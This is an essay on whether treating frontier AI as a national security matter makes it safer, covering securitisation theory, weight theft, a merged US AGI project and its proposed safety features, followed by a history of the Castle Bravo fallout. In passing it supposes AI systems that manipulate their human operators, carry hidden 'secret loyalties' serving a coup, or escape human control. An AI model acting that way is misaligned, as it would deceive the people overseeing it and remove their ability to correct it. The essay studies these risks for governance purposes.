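# National security control of frontier AI: does it make AI safer, or put deployment ahead of safety?

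## What it means to treat frontier AI as a national security matter

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build most of them and sell them for programming, research, office work and many other uses. The same models can help an attacker break into computer systems, and may one day help one make a biological weapon. Governments, especially the US government, have therefore begun to treat them as a national security matter. Officials test models before release, armed forces buy them, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Even people who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about whether these measures make it safer.

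Frontier AI has no fixed boundary. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by what the systems can do, with no threshold for their size or the computing power used to train them. It also includes the agents that developers build on top of the models, which plan and carry out tasks with little human help. Today's frontier models will soon be ordinary, which makes the term an awkward basis for government rules.

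### How an issue becomes a security issue

Scholars of international relations call what is happening to AI securitisation, which means recasting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures and a narrower circle of decision-makers seem justified. The standard account is in Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde's *Security* (1998). Most issues stay in ordinary politics, where ministers argue over them, legislatures vote on funding and courts review the result, but securitisation takes an issue out of that setting. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, according to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, yet terrorism led governments to suspend civil rights and build large surveillance programmes.

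The theory has four parts. First, someone with authority, such as a minister, a general or a commission of experts, has to declare the threat. With AI, companies do this too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes responses from several of them, including Anthropic and Amazon, to the US government's request for views on its AI plan, and finds national security language throughout.

The theory calls whatever is said to be under threat the referent object. For AI, this can be either humanity or the nation. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) covers 25 American documents and statements on AI. Most of the scientists and technical groups in the sample spoke of danger to humanity as a whole. The best-known example is a one-sentence statement from 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Others, such as the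 former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, spoke of danger to the "free world" from China. If humanity is at stake, a Chinese laboratory is a possible partner in avoiding a disaster, but if the nation is at stake, that laboratory is the threat and slowing down looks like losing.

A declaration of threat is only an attempt (a "securitising move", in the jargon) until its audience, the people whose consent matters, accepts it. Critics have found the audience the least developed part of the theory, because it is hard to say who belongs to it or how an observer would know that it had agreed. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, gives the example of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair never won over the public, but he won the vote in Parliament, which was enough. For AI the audience can be smaller still. The White House's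 order of June 2026 on early government access to new models relies on a classified threshold, as *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes. Voters can hardly accept or reject this threshold, because they are not allowed to read it.

The last element is exceptional measures. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on how governments talk about artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities, counts American export controls on semiconductors, curbs on Chinese investment in AI and visa limits on Chinese researchers as securitisation that has already succeeded. But the measures vary with the kind of danger people have in mind. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish a language of threat, which involves an adversary and justifies urgency and secrecy, from a language of risk, which has no enemy and calls for precautions and safety margins.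 They labelled passages by theme and counted the labels. In the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, 10.67% of the labels concerned militarisation and 3.34% regulation, and the report mentioned China 696 times. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the shares were 1.60% and 20.32%. Some of that gap is to be expected, since a security commission is bound to write about defence and an executive order is itself a way of regulating. But the gap also suggests that handing AI to a different part of government changes what officials there will look for.

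A securitised issue can still be a real threat. The term describes how people treat the issue, and they may be right to treat it that way. The concern behind the theory is the power this treatment gives the state. In an earlier essay, *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver argued that a state that calls something a security problem claims a "special right" to deal with it by whatever means it thinks necessary, and that those in charge can easily use this right for their own ends.

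A technology can be treated as a national security matter to different degrees. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht describes a spectrum that runs from the Manhattan Project and aircraft carriers, through energy production, to microelectronics and the internet. AI moves toward the Manhattan Project end when decisions about building or using it pass from civilians and companies to the security establishment. Writing in early 2025, Leicht thought that the United States had not moved far, and that people who called the shift inevitable were helping to bring it about. By June 2026, RUSI saw the clearest signs yet that the shift was under way.

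### Safety, security and alignment

Safety and security are different aims in AI policy and can conflict, although some languages have one word for both. Safety is freedom from unintended harm, including harm from accidents and from AI systems that act against their operators' intentions. Security is protection against deliberate acts by adversaries, such as theft, sabotage and misuse.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain the difference between safety and security with the example of a message sent down a wire. If noise on the line garbles the message, the receiver can detect it with a checksum, a short number that the sender computes from the message and the receiver computes again to compare. A checksum is useless against somebody who alters the message on purpose, because that person can compute a new one to match. The sender needs a code that depends on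 a secret key instead. Both problems corrupt the message, but they need different fixes, and people who are good at solving one may know little about the other.

Alignment, the degree to which an AI system reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, is a safety issue. Developers train modern models on enormous amounts of data instead of programming them line by line, so they cannot be sure what goals a model has learned. A model can therefore be misaligned without any attacker being involved, even in a guarded data centre that no foreign spy can reach.

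Not everyone uses "safety" and "security" this way. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, a large survey by independent experts, put malicious use under "safety". In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) use the older engineering sense of safety, keeping a system from harming its surroundings, and complain that AI developers have let "alignment" or even "capabilities" stand in for it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, still lists agreement on what "AI security" means as work to be done. Governments have added to the confusion by renaming their testing bodies. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department. RUSI reads both changes as a drift from safety to security, but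 a name alone is weak evidence of that, and what the staff test would be better evidence.

Some measures serve both national security and AI safety. The clearest example is protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that, for practical purposes, are the model. Whoever steals the weights can run the model without its developer's filters or monitoring, and nobody can recall the copy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine a US government that requires companies to protect their weights only to stop China from copying them. The same protection would also keep the model from criminals and terrorists, and would make it less likely that AI progress speeds up beyond anyone's control.

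Limiting who may examine a model reduces leaks and gives spies fewer chances to learn its weak points, but it also means fewer people look for faults. RUSI found that independent evaluators need more access as models grow more sophisticated, and that a regime that restricts access without settling what evaluators need "leaves the very people meant to provide assurance least able to give it". The June 2026 directive covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, so it would have shut out any who worked on safety. How much safety is lost in such a case depends on how often the people excluded would find faults that the remaining staff miss. Lin and colleagues describe the same tension on the technical side, where openness about how a model works helps engineers debug it but also helps attackers.

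### Four kinds of government involvement

"National security control" can mean several quite different things, and a government may do one of them well and another badly.

Treating frontier AI as a national security matter can protect models from theft. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, know how other intelligence agencies steal, and few companies do. Their help doesn't make a model behave better, but it seldom gets in the way of safety unless the secrecy around the weights spreads to test results and accident reports.

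A government can test models, as CAISI and the British institute do. How much this helps safety depends partly on what the testers look for. Testing whether a model would help somebody build a weapon gives very little information about whether the model would disobey its own operator. The benefit also depends on what happens after a bad result. The European Union's AI Office has powers under published law to demand access to a model and evaluate it, while an agency that tests by invitation may have no recourse if the company releases the model anyway.

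The government can buy models and use them. The main customer is the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which the executive branch has called the Department of War since September 2025. A big buyer can insist on high standards, and the American military has some. Khlaaf and Myers West cite its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, which requires engineers to eliminate hazards where they can and minimise the rest. But the Pentagon also wants models that work when it needs them, so it may end up with a dual mandate, a duty both to promote or use a technology and to judge whether it is safe. RUSI points out that being a trusted government partner can be worth a great deal commercially, which gives developers a reason to avoid disputes with the government.

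Finally, the state can own or direct AI development. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, and some in Washington have proposed a version of it for AI. RUSI reports that President Trump and other officials have looked favourably on a milder form, taking equity stakes in AI companies, after the government's deal for 10% of the chipmaker Intel. A state that runs the work has more power than any regulator to insist on safety, because it can give the order itself, but fewer people are in a position to object if it does not. Leicht worries that officials can dismiss outside experts by saying that those experts have not seen the secret capabilities, and outsiders cannot tell whether the officials are right.

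### The two claims and how to test them

Supporters of national security control argue that AI companies, busy competing with one another, guard their models poorly and test them by standards they set themselves. They say security agencies, which have long experience in keeping secrets, vetting staff and handling dangerous technology, can impose discipline that the companies lack.

Sceptics hold that these agencies want to deploy AI quickly, for military and political reasons, and will overrule safety concerns to do so. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of an arms race with China already speeds up military adoption of AI under lower safety standards. Sceptics also think secrecy mostly hides the damage.

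Both accounts are plausible, and examining motives more closely will not show which is right. AI has a record of only a few years, but security institutions have decades of experience managing nuclear weapons, naval reactors, missile defence and cryptography, all of which could go badly wrong. The same questions can be asked about those programmes and the AI cases.

It matters who wanted speed and why. The pressure may come from a real military danger, but also from an election, a budget deadline or a company's investors. The security agency is not always the party in a hurry. It also matters whether people wanted to build the technology quickly or put it into use quickly, because a country can rush research without rushing deployment.

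Another question is who could stop deployment. Many programmes have safety advisers, but far fewer have an independent safety authority, a body that can stop or delay a programme on safety grounds and does not answer to those who must deliver it. Such a body also needs a threshold to measure risk against. Khlaaf and Myers West rely heavily on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and a pioneer of modern risk analysis. Starr argued for a division of labour in which engineers estimate the risk and society decides how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people already tolerate in everyday life. The number is open to dispute, but having one gives an inspector clear grounds to refuse approval. AI has no agreed threshold of this kind.

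Another question is whether anyone recorded accidents and failures, whether the news reached people who could fix the fault, and whether the design or the rules then changed. The evidence can mislead, because a programme that hid its accidents may look safer than one that investigated them, and some of the relevant papers stay secret for decades.

The hardest question is what would probably have happened without the security agencies. Their record should be compared with what companies or civilian departments would have done in their place, and those have accidents too. This is especially hard to judge when older cases are compared with AI. Leicht observes that nuclear weapons might never have been built without government direction and money, whereas commercial AI pays for much of its own progress. Without the state, most of the nuclear danger would not exist, but companies would still have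 AI models and be racing to improve them. A weapons programme's bad safety record therefore does not show that AI would be safer under someone else's control.

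## The arguments for and against national security control of AI

Some supporters of national security control want the US government to build advanced AI itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the government will have some kind of project to build superintelligence (AI much smarter than people). Instead of being nationalised outright, the leading AI companies might "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with cloud providers and the government, and deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing does. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

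The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body, soon made a similar proposal. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) had 32 recommendations, and the top one was a Manhattan Project-like programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), as quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk. Axios noted in *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that neither Congress nor the Trump administration then planned to regulate AI much. People worried about careless companies might therefore have seen a government project as the only control available, although this one's stated purpose was speed.

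Dan Hendrycks, a leading AI safety advocate, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had just won a large defence contract. As Leicht describes it, the paper proposes that the great powers deter one another from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that rivals would begin with spying and cyberattacks and escalate if those failed. The doctrine gives security agencies a leading role, but it fits badly with the commission's plan, since a project openly racing to AGI would be an obvious target.

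### Is a government project inevitable?

Aschenbrenner's main claim is a forecast, and he leaves open whether the project will turn out well. If the forecast is right, debating whether to have a project is a waste of time, and it is better to start early than to start late in a panic.

Leicht thinks the forecast is partly self-fulfilling, because people adjust their proposals to the policy they expect and so make it more likely. Those who repeat the forecast often have something to gain. Established AI companies can use close ties with the government to keep out newcomers, and defence contractors want the contracts. Some safety advocates hope that Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product will accept safety rules for a strategic one. Leicht concedes that none of this makes the forecast false.

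Leicht also sees practical obstacles to a government takeover. Private investors already pay for AI development, competition already drives it, and a takeover would be expensive and unpopular with the technology executives in President Trump's coalition. In early 2025, when Trump announced Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. Events such as the order to Anthropic in June 2026 have since weakened this part of the argument, but the leading American AI companies remain separate in December 2026.

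Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, had allowed for this combination in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They expected the government to get heavily involved but pointed out that it could do so through contracts and partnerships, without merging projects. They argued that rising costs push towards fewer projects, but not necessarily just one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make money.

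### Theft, intelligence and secrecy

Arguments for control usually start with the theft of model weights. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. At the top two levels, companies may need help from their own country's intelligence agencies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab. Aschenbrenner considers the need for security almost enough by itself to justify a government project, because meeting it would require strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and physical defence of data centres.

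This is a good argument for government help, but a weaker one for government ownership. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the state could not protect several companies, or require them to meet a high security standard. They expect one merged project to be harder to steal from but also a more tempting target, so it might face heavier attacks sooner. It would have fewer security systems to defend, but if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to secure than the companies it replaced. They guess that merging would do more to protect models from less capable thieves than from China, which has great resources and the strongest motive. An advocate of merging can reply that when several companies have equally capable models, a thief only needs to steal from the least secure one.

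Security agencies also know things that companies don't. Aschenbrenner imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because some alignment measurements look ambiguous, just as they receive intelligence that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. Somebody has to weigh the two together, and a company would normally know only about the alignment measurements.

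But secret intelligence about a rival can be wrong, and it is hard for outsiders to correct. Hastings-Woodhouse recounts that several Manhattan Project scientists later believed mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the work less cautious than it should have been. The Chinese company DeepSeek caused a panic in January 2025 with its R1 model, though later analysis suggested that R1's performance was predictable from existing trends. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore separate the people who estimate a rival's progress from those who build AI, because the builders might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster.

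Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to catch. Leicht worries that officials could declare the whole balance of risks and benefits a national security matter and so remove it from public accountability. Aschenbrenner recognizes part of the problem. He recalls that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials. Confirmation would let senators question those officials, but it would not give independent researchers access to the model.

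### Would one project end the race?

A government could also merge competing projects or order them to stop, which no company can do. Aschenbrenner argues that commercial pressure could push every lab to rush, and that at least some would neglect safety. America's lead over China would help safety only if the labs agreed to give up part of it by slowing down. A single project could make that decision without an agreement between labs. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that it could also set one threshold for stopping work, whereas Anthropic's safety policy at the time allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was outpacing it. The Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, might provide the legal power to merge or stop projects, but lawyers dispute how far it reaches.

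Hadshar and Davidson agree that merging would reduce racing between Western companies. They are less sure that the reduction would be large, because regulation could prevent some of the racing anyway and teams inside one project can compete too. Competition can also improve safety, because companies look for faults in one another's products, publish safety research to look responsible, and may build safer systems if customers can tell the difference.

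The effect on competition with China is harder to judge. Pooling America's AI chips could lengthen the country's lead over China and leave more time to pause later. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow America down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. The American project might also be slow and bureaucratic. Leicht fears that government involvement would turn a commercial race into a military one, in which both sides have more reason to cut corners.

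Gideon Futerman argues in *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) that even a long lead might be politically impossible to use for safety. To get public money and emergency powers, officials would have to persuade the country that its survival depended on winning. They would then have to persuade it that there was time to wait. Futerman adds that the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort had failed. Aschenbrenner's plan does include offering rivals a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promising not to use it offensively against countries that gave up their own projects, but China might not believe that promise.

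### An illustrative calculation

Merging also reduces the number of chances for something to go wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that four companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, and that one disaster would ruin everyone. The chance that all four avoid disaster is 0.98⁴, or about 92.2%, so the total risk is about 7.8%. One merged project is safer only if its own risk is below that, but it could be nearly four times as dangerous as any one of the companies and still reduce the total.

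The limit moves when the assumptions change:

| Assumption about the projects | Merging is safer if the merged project's risk is below |
|---|---|
| Four independent companies, 2% each | 7.8% |
| Racing raises each company's risk to 4% | 15.1% |
| Extra caution lowers each company's risk to 1% | 3.9% |
| Half of each company's 2% comes from one flaw they all share | 4.9% |
| All four companies would fail together or not at all | 2.0% |
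| As in the first row, but merging also raises a Chinese project's risk from 2% to 4% | 5.8% |

The more recklessly the companies race, the stronger the case for merging them. Regulation that made each company more careful would weaken that case, which is why Hadshar and Davidson consider it so important whether regulation would work.

Independence means that one company is equally likely to fail whether or not another does. That is doubtful for AI companies, which use similar methods and hire from the same small pool of researchers. If all four relied on the same faulty test for dangerous behaviour, they might all miss the same danger, and merging them would reduce risk far less than in the first row.

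The example also counts risk by project, but the danger may come from each new model. If a merged project trained as many models as the four companies would have, at the same risk per model, it would be no safer. The calculation also leaves out theft and the abuse of power.

### Who judges the risk?

Supporters of control also say that governments know how to run dangerous technology. Aschenbrenner observes that private companies help make parts for American nuclear weapons but may not possess a finished one. Courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the government's use of force, while the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". Without a government chain of command, a chief executive might in effect hold military power.

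Aschenbrenner acknowledges the government's weaknesses. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about a possible atomic bomb in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant. British officials concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored their report for months. Aschenbrenner is "not confident" that a government project would handle superintelligence competently, and argues only that companies would do worse.

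Khlaaf and Myers West fear that armed forces and their suppliers are setting aside the skills that might justify such trust. Once society has decided how much risk to accept, safety engineers make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. They can state the required reliability as a number. The strictest of four common reliability grades allows a protective system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies have borrowed the term "safety case" but attach it to claims without numbers, such as a claim that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe". Regulators certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, and Khlaaf and Myers West say a good score on general puzzles gives no comparable assurance about a model that helps select targets.

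Khlaaf and Myers West's main military example is Task Force Lima. The Pentagon set it up to work out how to evaluate large AI models for defence use. It tested general capabilities instead of using established safety methods, and ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Meanwhile, the Navy's chief information officer was advising against operational use of commercial models because of their security weaknesses. Khlaaf and Myers West also point out that when armed forces buy commercial AI, the company conceals how the model works and the military conceals how it performs.

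Khlaaf and Myers West object to haste and to AI companies' influence more than to security agencies themselves, and they want the military to apply its own standards. They do not identify a military AI accident that those standards would have prevented, so their case rests on how the institutions work. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy, covered later, offers a more recent test of their argument. Their methods may also be little help with a model that pursues goals nobody anticipated, because a safety case needs a defined use and a list of hazards. Khlaaf and Myers West consider such dangers speculative, but Aschenbrenner and Hastings-Woodhouse count them among the main reasons for national security control.

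### Power, and Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

Hadshar and Davidson describe how a merged project would put a great deal of power in a few hands. No rival would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and the project would be under less pressure to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the president than any of several companies could be. They also warn of "secret loyalties", hidden biases that make an AI system serve a small group. A group planning a coup could install these more easily because fewer outside experts would be able to find them.

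Good design could reduce the danger, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models or by forbidding the project to lobby politicians. But Hadshar and Davidson note that it is easier to abandon such policies than to escape competition. Leicht adds that the change would be hard to reverse, because once information is secret, contractors are established and the Pentagon has a budget to defend, many people have reasons to keep things as they are. This is plausible, though Leicht offers no past case as evidence.

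Leicht has two further objections. Securitisation could leave other countries with much less access to advanced AI, and the resulting inequality might itself lead to war. It could also damage the competitive industry that put America ahead.

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that merging Western AI projects is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They are more confident that the answer is unclear, and say no one should be very sure that merging would be good.

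Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do, and they have not modelled the trade-off against the risks of concentrated power. For someone who puts it at 50%, avoiding that catastrophe may matter more than who would hold power if humans stayed in control. Another possible reply is that a bureaucratic project would be slow, leaving more time to solve safety problems before models became dangerous. A third is an analogy with nuclear weapons, which few people think would be safer with several private owners. Hadshar and Davidson say they would be wrong if only a single project could be made secure, if regulation of companies failed, or if China could not speed up much.

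They think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. In one compromise, a central project would do only the basic training and safety tests, and competing companies would then adapt the models and sell access to them. In another, the companies would stay separate but would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies, starting with a pilot, and argues that it would be more legitimate and less threatening than a purely national project.

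### Whose survival?

Governments can view AI as a danger to humanity or as a prize that a rival nation might win. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied how they choose between these two views, and called the attempt to treat something as a threat to all humanity "macrosecuritisation". The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the abstract of his dissertation, which has three main cases: international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. Sears found that such attempts fail when the great powers come to fear one another more than the shared danger.

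Futerman applies this to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three concern a race with China and only one clearly concerns the danger of AI itself. Word counts are crude evidence, but these are consistent with Aschenbrenner's stated view that America must win.

The choice affects which policies people will consider, and Futerman complains that Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause almost without argument. Scientists who wanted international control of atomic energy after the Second World War lost influence once the security establishment took charge. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal for such control, failed partly because America already had the bomb and the Soviet Union would not stop building one until America gave up its own. Futerman argues that an agreement might be easier now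 because nobody has superintelligence yet. If governments believed, as Aschenbrenner does, that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, one of them might attack before a rival finished building it.

It is hard to tell from such cases whether the language of national security causes rivalry or merely accompanies it. Sears's explanation includes the stability of the balance of power and the interests of domestic groups, as well as leaders' beliefs. Governments can also cite danger to humanity as a reason to take emergency powers. Hobson's *Existential security* (2023) questions Sears's largely favourable view of treating such dangers as security matters to give them higher priority. Futerman accepts that some security measures are useful, including better protection for model weights, but thinks ordinary politics can deliver them.

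### Safety features for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should merge AI projects, but proposes seven safety features to make a merged project less dangerous. The proposals draw partly on loosely scripted interviews with an unstated number of specialists. Much of their detail comes from existing institutions, such as nuclear regulators, but no AGI project has tried them.

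1. Staff would report dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after set increases in computing power, and whenever a listed capability appeared. Urgent warnings would use a channel like the government's CRITIC system, which in its first year cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Staff could also dissent anonymously through a representative.
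2. Any technical employee could halt a training run at once, with more senior approval needed to keep it stopped. The person who carries out the halt would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.
3. A civilian board of technical experts would have legal power from Congress to approve or forbid the training of larger models and their use inside the project.
4. One team would audit the project's safety practices, while another would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage and have no part in deciding what to do about it.
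5. A separate division would track rivals' progress and plan for crises, including a stolen model, a threatened attack and an attempted coup from within.
6. A laboratory outside the project would develop ways to check that countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI, such as controls built into chips.
7. The project would limit how far AI could speed up its own development. If research went 30 times faster, human reviewers might need 30 times as many hours to keep up.

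The board matters most to who could stop deployment. Before each major step, technical teams would have to show that the risk was acceptable, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse rejects two weaker models. The scientists who advised the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee on the use of the bomb had no vote, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board makes recommendations that the Energy Department must respond to but can reject. The proposed board would resemble the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose decisions bind reactor operators. It would be an independent safety authority if its members did not answer to officials who wanted to move quickly. The suggested method of choosing members, presidential appointment and Senate confirmation, would help but could not guarantee that independence. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project from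 ignoring such checks once it had enormous power, a question that an act of Congress only partly answers.

The rules would also slow the project down. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody yet knows how to make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that a project following the rules would probably have to pause, whereas the commission had asked Congress for a project that would race.

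## Fallout from American nuclear tests, 1946 to 1974

In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency with five commissioners, to take over the American nuclear programme from the army. Its first job was to make bombs. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, Congress also required the agency to encourage nuclear power and regulate its safety, without burdening the new industry so heavily that it could not grow. The agency kept its weapons work and a share in the Navy's reactors, which have a very different record and are discussed later.

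The conflict between building weapons and judging their safety was older than the 1954 law. The Navy held the first peacetime tests in July 1946 at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands. According to a United Nations human rights report, American officials had asked Bikini's 167 inhabitants to leave temporarily for "the good of mankind". The United States had exploded 67 devices in the islands by August 1958. In January 1951 the Commission also began testing smaller bombs in Nevada.

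### Why people stayed on the islands

The worst accident was Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini on 1 March 1954. The most detailed account is Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo* (2013). One of them worked for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the other for a Pentagon agency. They defend the test's organisers on several points but also quote documents that make the organisers look bad.

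Army general Percy Clarkson commanded the joint task force that ran the Pacific tests, and Alvin Graves of Los Alamos was its scientific director. Their job was to get the tests done, and no independent safety authority could overrule them.

In November 1952 an earlier task force had tested the first full-scale hydrogen device, Ivy Mike. Nobody knew how fallout from such a large explosion would behave, so the task force put the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, on a ship for three days. Scientists found very little fallout and could account for only about 5% of the debris. Many supposed the rest was trapped in the stratosphere, where it would lose most of its radioactivity before coming down. In December 1953 a meeting on worldwide fallout concluded that if Mike's debris had come down, no measurement would have detected it.

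By then the planners of the next series, Castle, were less worried about fallout. Mike's had seemed harmless, and military budgets were shrinking. A 1953 planning document called for "every effort" to avoid evacuating islanders. It also ruled out firing if anyone expected a health hazard on populated islands, or radiation conditions likely to bring "adverse criticism".

Meanwhile the programme had become more urgent. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a half-megaton device of a kind that a bomber could carry. The American device Mike had weighed 80,000 pounds and filled a three-storey building. The president wanted a deliverable American bomb as soon as possible, and Bravo was the main step towards one.

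Thomas Shipman, who ran the health division at Los Alamos, warned in 1953 that there could never be "any positive assurance" that fallout would miss inhabited islands. That December Clarkson told the US Pacific command there was a "remote possibility" of trouble on those islands. The command thought it politically undesirable to move people in advance. It also refused to set aside ships for an emergency, so the task force had to plan on using its own security ships.

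### How the forecast failed

The planners added safety margins to their fallout forecast by counting fallout for 12 hours instead of the usual six, including finer particles and widening the sector where debris might land. But they modelled the cloud as a cylinder 15 miles wide that stopped at the base of the stratosphere, about 60,000 feet up. They expected particles to fall at 5,000 feet an hour, so anything from higher up would take more than 12 hours to land. They assumed it would be too weak and scattered by then to hurt anyone.

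Bravo's cloud rose above 115,000 feet and was 75 miles across after ten minutes. It was full of coarse coral debris, which fell much faster than planners had assumed. The centre line of the expected fallout passed 45 miles from Rongelap, an inhabited atoll east of Bikini. That distance was reasonable for a 15-mile cloud, but Bravo's was five times as wide and still growing. Potentially lethal fallout began reaching Rongelap's northern islands within five hours.

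In July 1953, Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, reported possible fallout from the part of the cloud that reached the stratosphere. Because of this uncertainty, the task force rejected its own weather officer's proposal to relax the rules on wind direction, but it still treated fallout from the stratosphere as an academic question.

The explosion was also far bigger than its designers predicted, at 15 megatons instead of five to six, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. They had told the task force on 18 February that 15 was possible, though unlikely. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the atolls would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield, because a later test of 6.9 megatons made a cloud 45 miles across in ten minutes. That is three times the forecast width, so they are probably right that the model was at fault. But a smaller explosion would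 probably have done less harm.

The test schedule also had an effect, partly by delaying the shot. The bomb was ready by 27 February, and the winds on that day or the next would have been somewhat better, but Clarkson's orders were not to fire before 1 March. Graves complained afterwards that it would be better to prepare early and "fire when the weather is suitable".

The need for data probably did more harm. The task force fired four of the six Castle bombs from barges, partly because an explosion over deep water throws up less solid debris, but Bravo had to stand on the reef because scientists needed long instrument pipes to measure how it worked. Dropping the bombs from aircraft would have greatly reduced the fallout, but a planning document called this "unsound" when information was "of paramount importance". Safety was also an argument against air drops, because a heavily loaded bomber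 would have had to take off near Honolulu with an experimental device that lacked the safety features of production weapons. The next section covers those features.

### Two days of delay

Early on the afternoon of the test, the American weather station on Rongerik, the next atoll to the east, reported radiation beyond the top of its monitor's scale. Headquarters doubted the reading because similar monitors had broken before and an aircraft due to pass Rongerik had found clean air. But the aircraft had not gone near the atoll. Crews did not radio their positions, so headquarters had relied on the flight plan, which the crew had changed. That evening commanders asked for two survey flights, but the messages sat in the command ship's radio room for about 12 hours.

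An air force captain reached Rongerik the next morning and began evacuating the servicemen on his own initiative. A destroyer collected the people of Rongelap the day after that. Nobody had told the islanders what to do about fallout, but Jabwe, their health practitioner, had closed the wells and told people not to drink the water.

Kunkle and Ristvet give these early estimates of external radiation in roentgens, a unit of exposure. The estimates don't include radiation from material that people swallowed or breathed in.

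| Group | People | Estimated dose (roentgens) | Evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rongelap | 64 | 130 | 3 March |
| Fishing party on Ailinginae | 18 | 80 | 3 March |
| American servicemen on Rongerik | 28 | 78 | 2 March |
| Utirik | 154 | 17 | 4 March |
| Ailuk | about 401 | 13 over a lifetime | never |

The task force's limit for its own staff was 3.9 roentgens. Officials expected people on Ailuk to receive a lifetime dose of just under 20 roentgens, and decided this was acceptable because it was below the limit for the crews who flew through the clouds. Those crews were trained volunteers. Two more destroyers were available for an evacuation, and evacuating Ailuk on 4 March would have cut the dose to about a third. The decision not to evacuate Ailuk may have been made because getting people off Utirik through heavy surf had been dangerous, but Kunkle and Ristvet think there is a case that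 it was wrong.

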